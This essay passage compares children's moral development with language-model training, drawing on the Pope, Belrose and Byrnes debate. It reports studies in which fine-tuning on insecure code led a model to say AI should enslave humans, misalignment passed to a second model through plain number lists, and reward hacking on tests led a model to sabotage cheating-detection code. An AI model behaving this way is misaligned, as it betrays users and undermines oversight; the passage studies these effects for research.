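Pope thought one experiment had narrowed the difference in timing. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) scored text during pretraining instead of at the end, which he compared to a reward system that works throughout childhood. But in the version he describes, the researchers labelled passages as good or bad, and the model learned to predict both. Developers could then ask for good text by supplying the good label. Pope says this is basically prompting, so it is more like telling a child which of her relatives behave well than like rewarding her.

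### Minds that prediction built

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that people who dismiss language models as mere next-word predictors confuse how a mind formed with what it does. Evolution couldn't store a mother's face or the local language in the genome, so it produced brains that learn, largely by predicting what they will sense next. AI companies similarly couldn't write out everything a model should know, so they had it learn by prediction.

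On Alexander's account, a girl may have learned to add partly because addition predicted what her teacher would say after "three plus three is", but when she does a sum now, she just carries the one. He gives a similar example from Anthropic's model Claude. Researchers studying how it predicts where a line of text will break found that it tracks the line's length with a spiral in six dimensions, which no one would have expected from the prediction task.

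This is a good answer to the claim that a system trained to predict can't reason, but it doesn't show that such a system will care about anything in particular. Similarly, a girl who can predict her brother's smiles isn't necessarily kind.

### Copying without wanting to

People can predict an action without taking it, as when a girl predicts that her cousin will grab the last biscuit but doesn't grab it herself. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that prediction and action are not separate in a model fresh from pretraining, because it outputs whatever it predicts will come next. If it predicts that the cousin in a story will grab the biscuit, it writes that he grabs it, so it imitates people without any desire to.

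A child watching her cousin predicts what she will see and hear, but to copy him she has to send commands to her own muscles, and there is no simple way to turn those predictions into commands. Byrnes believes that children copy others only because they want to, but his contrast with pretraining holds even if he is wrong about that. A child who copies out of habit still copies some people and not others, whereas pretraining teaches a model to continue the writing of honest and dishonest people equally well.

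In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) gives rough figures for the difference. When a language model does something skilful, he says, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a human would have written the same thing in that situation. For a future AI that worked like a brain, 99 per cent would be that the action was part of a plan it was pursuing because of past and present rewards. These figures aren't measurements, and the first looks too high for models trained on checked answers, because that training can reward solutions nobody wrote down. As developers rely more on such training, a model's behaviour depends more on reward and less on human example.

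Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who co-wrote with Pope the essay Byrnes was answering, denies that people separate expectation from desire so cleanly. People do sometimes act as they expect themselves to. A boy who thinks of himself as lazy may not start his homework, although he would like to have done it. This makes human behaviour a little more like pretraining, but the boy can still predict what his hard-working sister will do without doing it too.

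### Who controls the reward

Parents can give a child a sticker, but they can't control how much she enjoys it. Pope and Belrose, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, accept that parents have to influence the brain from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, and that children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told just to rebel. Even so, they find it "striking" how well these crude methods work. Developers can inspect and change every weight, choose all the training data, and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," they write. If parents usually succeed with such limited control, developers should do better.

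The argument assumes that the parents' methods made the children kind. Byrnes finds that almost as absurd as crediting parents with their children's four-chambered hearts. He credits innate social drives instead, and guesses that describing the important ones would take hundreds of lines of computer code. Nobody knows what that code would contain. If he is right, the fact that most children turn out well is poor evidence that external rewards can produce good values in a system without those drives. Twin studies support him on kindness, but less so on religion and politics.

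Byrnes adds that the ratings used to train models don't reproduce those drives. They record adult preferences, which differ from the drives as an adult's sense of humour differs from whatever makes a baby laugh. That could be an advantage, because developers who can train a model on adult standards may not need to know how children arrive at them. But a model trained on ratings also learns the raters' mistakes. Pope accepts on AXRP that training favours answers people rate highly, and that these may not be the best.

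The same reward can also teach different things. Pope describes pretrained models that already represented whether one sentence logically implied another. When researchers fine-tuned them to answer that question, some instead relied on how many words the two sentences shared. Both methods gave the right answers on the training examples, so the models that relied on shared words made mistakes only on new examples. Similarly, a girl whose father praises her for sharing could learn to share in general, or only when he is watching.

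Pope and Belrose expect training to remove hidden bad aims, because the circuits behind them could be doing something more useful for the task. Byrnes objects that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He suspects this is because the brain edits desires more crudely than training edits networks. If so, a model might be easier to correct than a child in this respect.

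Byrnes finds both the optimistic case and some pessimistic cases plausible for AI trained as language models were in 2023. His main objection is that the optimistic case may not apply to other designs. A person can stare into space for ten minutes, solve a hard problem and permanently learn something from it, whereas a language model's weights don't change while it works.

### Narrow lessons with wide effects

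Since developers can set a model's training signals exactly, they can test how far a lesson spreads. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and got code with a security flaw that nobody mentioned. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

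The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. So the code alone didn't cause the change, which also depended on whether the model was betraying the user or helping them by writing it.

Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI examined the internal activity of models that had changed in this way. They found a pattern that was also strong when a model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening this pattern increased or reduced the bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. The model had apparently learned what such characters are like during pretraining, and training on flawed code made it respond like one.

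This looks a little like Grusec and Redler's experiment, in which eight-year-olds became more generous in new situations after being told that they were helpful people. But children don't seem to generalise bad conduct so readily. In Hartshorne and May's tests, cheating in one setting only weakly predicted cheating in another. Those tests compared children with each other and didn't train anyone to cheat, so they aren't conclusive, but they give no reason to think that teaching a child one dishonest trick would make her values worse in general.

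### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a kind of imitation that has no obvious counterpart in childhood. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the word "owl" never appeared in the lists. When the numbers came from a model that had learned to write insecure code, nearly 10 per cent of the second model's answers to open questions were misaligned.

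The effect largely disappeared when the two models started with different weights. The researchers proved why a shared start matters. If two networks begin with the same weights and one takes a small enough step towards matching the other's outputs, that step can't move its weights further from the other's, whatever the outputs are about. A girl who copies her cousin's counting doesn't start with his brain, so she won't pick up his taste in animals that way. If she comes to share it, she has probably seen him show it, for example by playing with his toy owl.

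### Cheating with permission

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what happens when reinforcement learning rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and that could be passed this way. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to show other misconduct in tests that it had not been trained to show, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to undermine the work 12 per cent of the time.

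Ordinary training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks. The researchers got better results when they repeated the training with a note telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They compare this to party games in which players have to lie and don't think of themselves as dishonest.

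The same reward for the same acts therefore had very different effects, depending on what the model had read about those acts. The researchers had deliberately told it about the tricks, and most of the misconduct occurred in situations they had invented, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often misconduct happens in ordinary use. But the comparison between the two kinds of training is fair, because the difference between them was the note.

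Shard theory can explain the result fairly easily. With the note in place, reward may have strengthened something like "do what the instructions allow" instead of "get away with it". Similarly, in Aronfreed and Parke's experiments on punishment, giving children a reason changed what they learned from a late reprimand. In both cases, someone who knew only when the reward or punishment came couldn't have predicted what the learner would take from it.

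### If children mostly copy and infer

The more children get their values from imitation and inference, the more their development resembles pretraining rather than training on ratings. A model can learn from text what people regard as cruel or fair without being rewarded for it, much as a child can work out a rule from a few examples. This gives developers a different reason for hope, because a model that has read a great deal about human standards already represents them, and later training may only need to make it act on them. Betley's experiment shows that later training can also make a model act against those standards.

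Text may be an uneven source of values, however, because it contains much more of what people say about kindness than of what they do when they have sweets to share and nobody is looking. In the bowling experiments, preaching changed how children talked about giving, while an adult's example changed how much they gave. To find out whether a model has learned more than how to talk well about honesty, developers have to test it on tasks where a dishonest shortcut would help it succeed.

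The comparison is weakest as an argument that developers can instil good values in models because parents do so in children. If children become kind mainly because they are disposed to care what other people feel and to adopt the standards of those around them, rewards work on a learner who is already inclined to understand what they are meant to teach. Developers control a model's rewards far better than any parent controls a child's, but they have to get that inclination from human text or from training, and nobody yet knows how closely the result resembles a child's inclination.
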